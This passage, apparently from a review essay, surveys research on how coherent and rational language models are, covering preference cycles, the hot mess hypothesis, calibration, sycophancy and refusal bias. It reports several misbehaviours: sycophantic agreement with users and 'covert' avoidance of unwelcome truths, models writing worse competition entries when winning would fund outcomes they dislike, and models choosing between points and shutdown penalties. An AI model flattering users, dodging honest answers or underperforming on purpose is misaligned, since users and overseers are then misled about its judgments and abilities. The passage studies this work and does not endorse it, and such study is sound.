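A model's choices could also be inconsistent because it switches between several coherent rankings. Suppose a model ranks three options A-B-C a third of the time, B-C-A a third of the time and C-A-B the rest. Two thirds of the time it will choose A over B, and it will choose B over C and C over A equally often, although no single ranking contains a cycle.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for this in seven open-weight models. The models compared cities by population, isotopes by half-life, jokes by funniness, and people by which of them a runaway car should hit. The researchers estimated how many orderings each model's choices seemed to mix. The table compares an older and a newer model from each of two families. Estimates with an asterisk are unreliable because the fitting procedure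 did not converge properly.

| Model | City populations | Half-lives | Jokes | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.8* |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.1 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

The newer Qwen model is more unified on facts and jokes but not on moral dilemmas. The newer Gemma model is more unified on moral dilemmas and much less so on jokes. There is no general trend, but two families are weak evidence. All seven models are also small compared with the best ones.

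Chawla and colleagues argue that no single ordering with random noise can explain the inconsistencies. Their test assumes that every option has the same amount of noise. Under that assumption, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. The model in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own noise, so it can break this rule. If A and B have means of 2 and 1 and almost no noise, while C has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, A nearly always beats B but beats C only 58 percent of the time. Breaking the rule therefore doesn't necessarily refute that model, but a cycle in the majority choices does. Chawla and colleagues found one in GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

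### Do the preferences guide behaviour?

An instrumentally rational agent that wants something will work for it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this in seven models. The models' choices were coherent enough that a utility function fitted to them predicted 94 percent of new choices. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

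Other models judged the entries without knowing about the sponsor. They preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models that wrote the entries were able to do better. When the prompt stressed the importance of doing well, the judges preferred the resulting entry 76.8 percent of the time.

If the fitted utilities describe the models' goals, the models are failing to pursue those goals, which is a failure of instrumental rationality. The utilities may instead only summarise how models answer questions about preferences. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional, although they did write worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. In any case, a low rate of preference cycles doesn't show that a model acts to get what it ranks highest.

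Even a model's preferences about its own fate often don't affect its behaviour. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) told eight models to maximise their points in a game by picking 1, 2 or 3. In most versions, picking 3 brought a penalty, such as shutdown or less computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, picking 2 earned free time. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence met the researchers' criteria for a coherent trade-off, and 26 showed no trade-off. But if a model doesn't mind being shut down and has been told to maximise points, it is coherent for it to pick 3, the highest-scoring option, every time, so the absence of a trade-off isn't evidence of incoherence.

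A model's choices may be a better guide to its behavior than its stated preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) inferred models' preferences from their choices with uncertain outcomes. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions much better than the stated ones did.

Models are also inconsistent when they estimate what people want. If a person would pay $12 for a mug and $5 for a pen, they should be willing to pay $7 to swap the pen for the mug. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers to such questions and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. An assistant that shops for someone using these estimates could buy different things depending on which question its developer had it ask.

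### The hot mess hypothesis

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. The evidence was an informal survey, which *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports alongside new experiments. Volunteers listed 60 AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known people and organisations. One group ranked them all by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence, meaning how well one fixed set of goals could explain their behaviour. Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

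The survey measured impressions, and only 11 people, all acquaintances of Sohl-Dickstein, did the ranking. They agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. The result may also reflect how hard it is to understand an intelligent creature's reasons. A sea anemone does so few things that one goal seems to explain them all, whereas a crow may have good reasons for actions that look pointless to us.

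Hägele and colleagues, a team that includes Sohl-Dickstein, replaced impressions with measurements. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error. They mainly used a measure based on probabilities, but a version with squared distances is easier to follow. In that version, an answer to a four-option question is a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The total error is the average squared distance between the model's answers and the correct one.

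| Answers to the same question over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Each option a quarter of the time | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Right 90 percent of the time, otherwise always the same wrong option | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The last model is the best of the three but has the highest incoherence, because its few errors are all departures from its usual answer. A model can therefore be more incoherent without being more erratic overall. For example, if both parts of the error are smaller in a larger model, with squared bias falling from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, incoherence still rises from 25 to 50 percent.

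The effect of model size on coherence depended on how hard the questions were. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as these models got larger, so size did more to help them learn the target than to help them move towards it reliably.

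The strongest pattern was that Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models were all more incoherent on questions they reasoned about for longer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared each model's shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent but about equally accurate.

This still doesn't show that long reasoning makes models incoherent, since an attempt may run long because the model has started down a confusing line of thought. Researchers have to set the length of reasoning to measure its effect. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger budget for reasoning, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests difficulty causes both the long reasoning and the inconsistent answers.

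This kind of inconsistency is fairly easy to reduce when a task can be repeated. Averaging several answers from o4-mini left the bias unchanged but reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, so averaging ten cut it to about a tenth. Averaging can't correct an action that an agent has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their evidence is rather indirect. A model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a mistaken belief, and its consistency is weak evidence about whether it has goals. They also tested models from 2025, and the best current ones are far more capable.

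These results don't contradict the fall in preference cycles, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still make different mistakes each time it attempts a hard problem.

### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct. Ren and colleagues found that the link between calibration and capability depends almost entirely on how calibration is measured. Across chat models, accuracy correlated 0.955 with performance on the Brier score, the squared-error measure that the forecasting tournament used for people. It correlated only 0.20 with a measure of calibration alone.

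The Brier score also rewards accuracy, which explains the difference. Suppose that one model gets 60 percent of questions right and always says it is 60 percent sure, while another gets 90 percent right and always says it is certain. Counting only the confidence in the chosen answer, their scores are

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

and

0.9 × (1 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0 − 1)² = 0.10.

A lower Brier score is better, so the overconfident model gets the better score. Someone who compared models this way could easily conclude that more capable models are better calibrated, when they mostly just give more correct answers. Ren and colleagues also found that chat models were worse calibrated than base models, which have only learned to predict text, so the later training that makes a model a useful assistant seems to have damaged its calibration.

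Some newer models do much better. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 answered 83.8 percent of a set of chemistry questions correctly and stated an average confidence of 0.838. Confidence and accuracy were much further apart for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The averages could match even if a model were far too sure of some answers and not sure enough of others, so the researchers also grouped answers by confidence and measured the gap between confidence and accuracy within each group. For Opus 4.6, the average gap was only 0.027.

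A gap of zero would not be enough to make a model's confidence useful. A model that gave 83.8 percent as its confidence in every answer would have no gap, but nobody could use that number to decide which answers to check.

Developers can also improve a model's calibration without making it more capable. The same researchers trained a small model to state its confidence better, and its average gap fell modestly, from 0.157 to 0.141, with no loss of accuracy.

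When a model's answers to the same question vary from run to run, its confidence could refer to its average success rate or to a single answer. Suppose it gets a question right in six attempts out of ten. If it is predicting how it will do on the question, its confidence should be 60 percent. If it is judging an answer it has just given, it should ideally be very confident when the answer is correct and very doubtful when it is wrong. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two and calls a match with the average success rate "capability calibration". A model could be good at one and bad at the other.

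Forecasts of future events would be a stronger test than exam questions, because the answers can't be in the training data. But comparisons between models would still need to separate calibration from accuracy.

### Telling users what they want to hear

In the models that Ren and colleagues examined, more capable models tended to be more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with the user. The correlation between capability and sycophancy score was −0.67, where a higher score means less sycophancy. Training on human ratings can teach a model to agree, but it can't fully explain this result, because the correlation was almost the same among base models, at −0.66. More capable models may be better at inferring the user's beliefs from a prompt and continuing the text to match. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

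Sycophancy could be a failure of rationality, if the user's opinion leads the model to misjudge the evidence, or of honesty, if the model judges the evidence correctly but agrees with the user anyway. We can't tell which it is from the model's answer alone.

Newer models may avoid unwelcome truths in a less obvious way. In the study by Wang and colleagues, all 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the user would probably not want to hear. The effect was 310 points on the Elo scale, which comes from chess ratings and converts a difference d into a probability of

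1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With d at −310, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. The evidence doesn't fully support that name, because declining to answer is different from giving a flattering answer, and the models had to leave one of the two questions unanswered. Some other feature that the questions shared may also have led the models to avoid them.

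Models may also treat a request differently depending on who makes it. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others. It varied the user's nationality, the language of the request, and whether the user was a person or an AI agent. The odds of refusal were about twice as high for AI agents as for people, and this odds ratio grew by 20 percent with each standard deviation of capability. The ratio did not grow significantly for other requests that models often refuse, though the two trends did not differ significantly from each other. A model may have good reason to be wary of an AI agent that seeks power, so this bias isn't clearly irrational.
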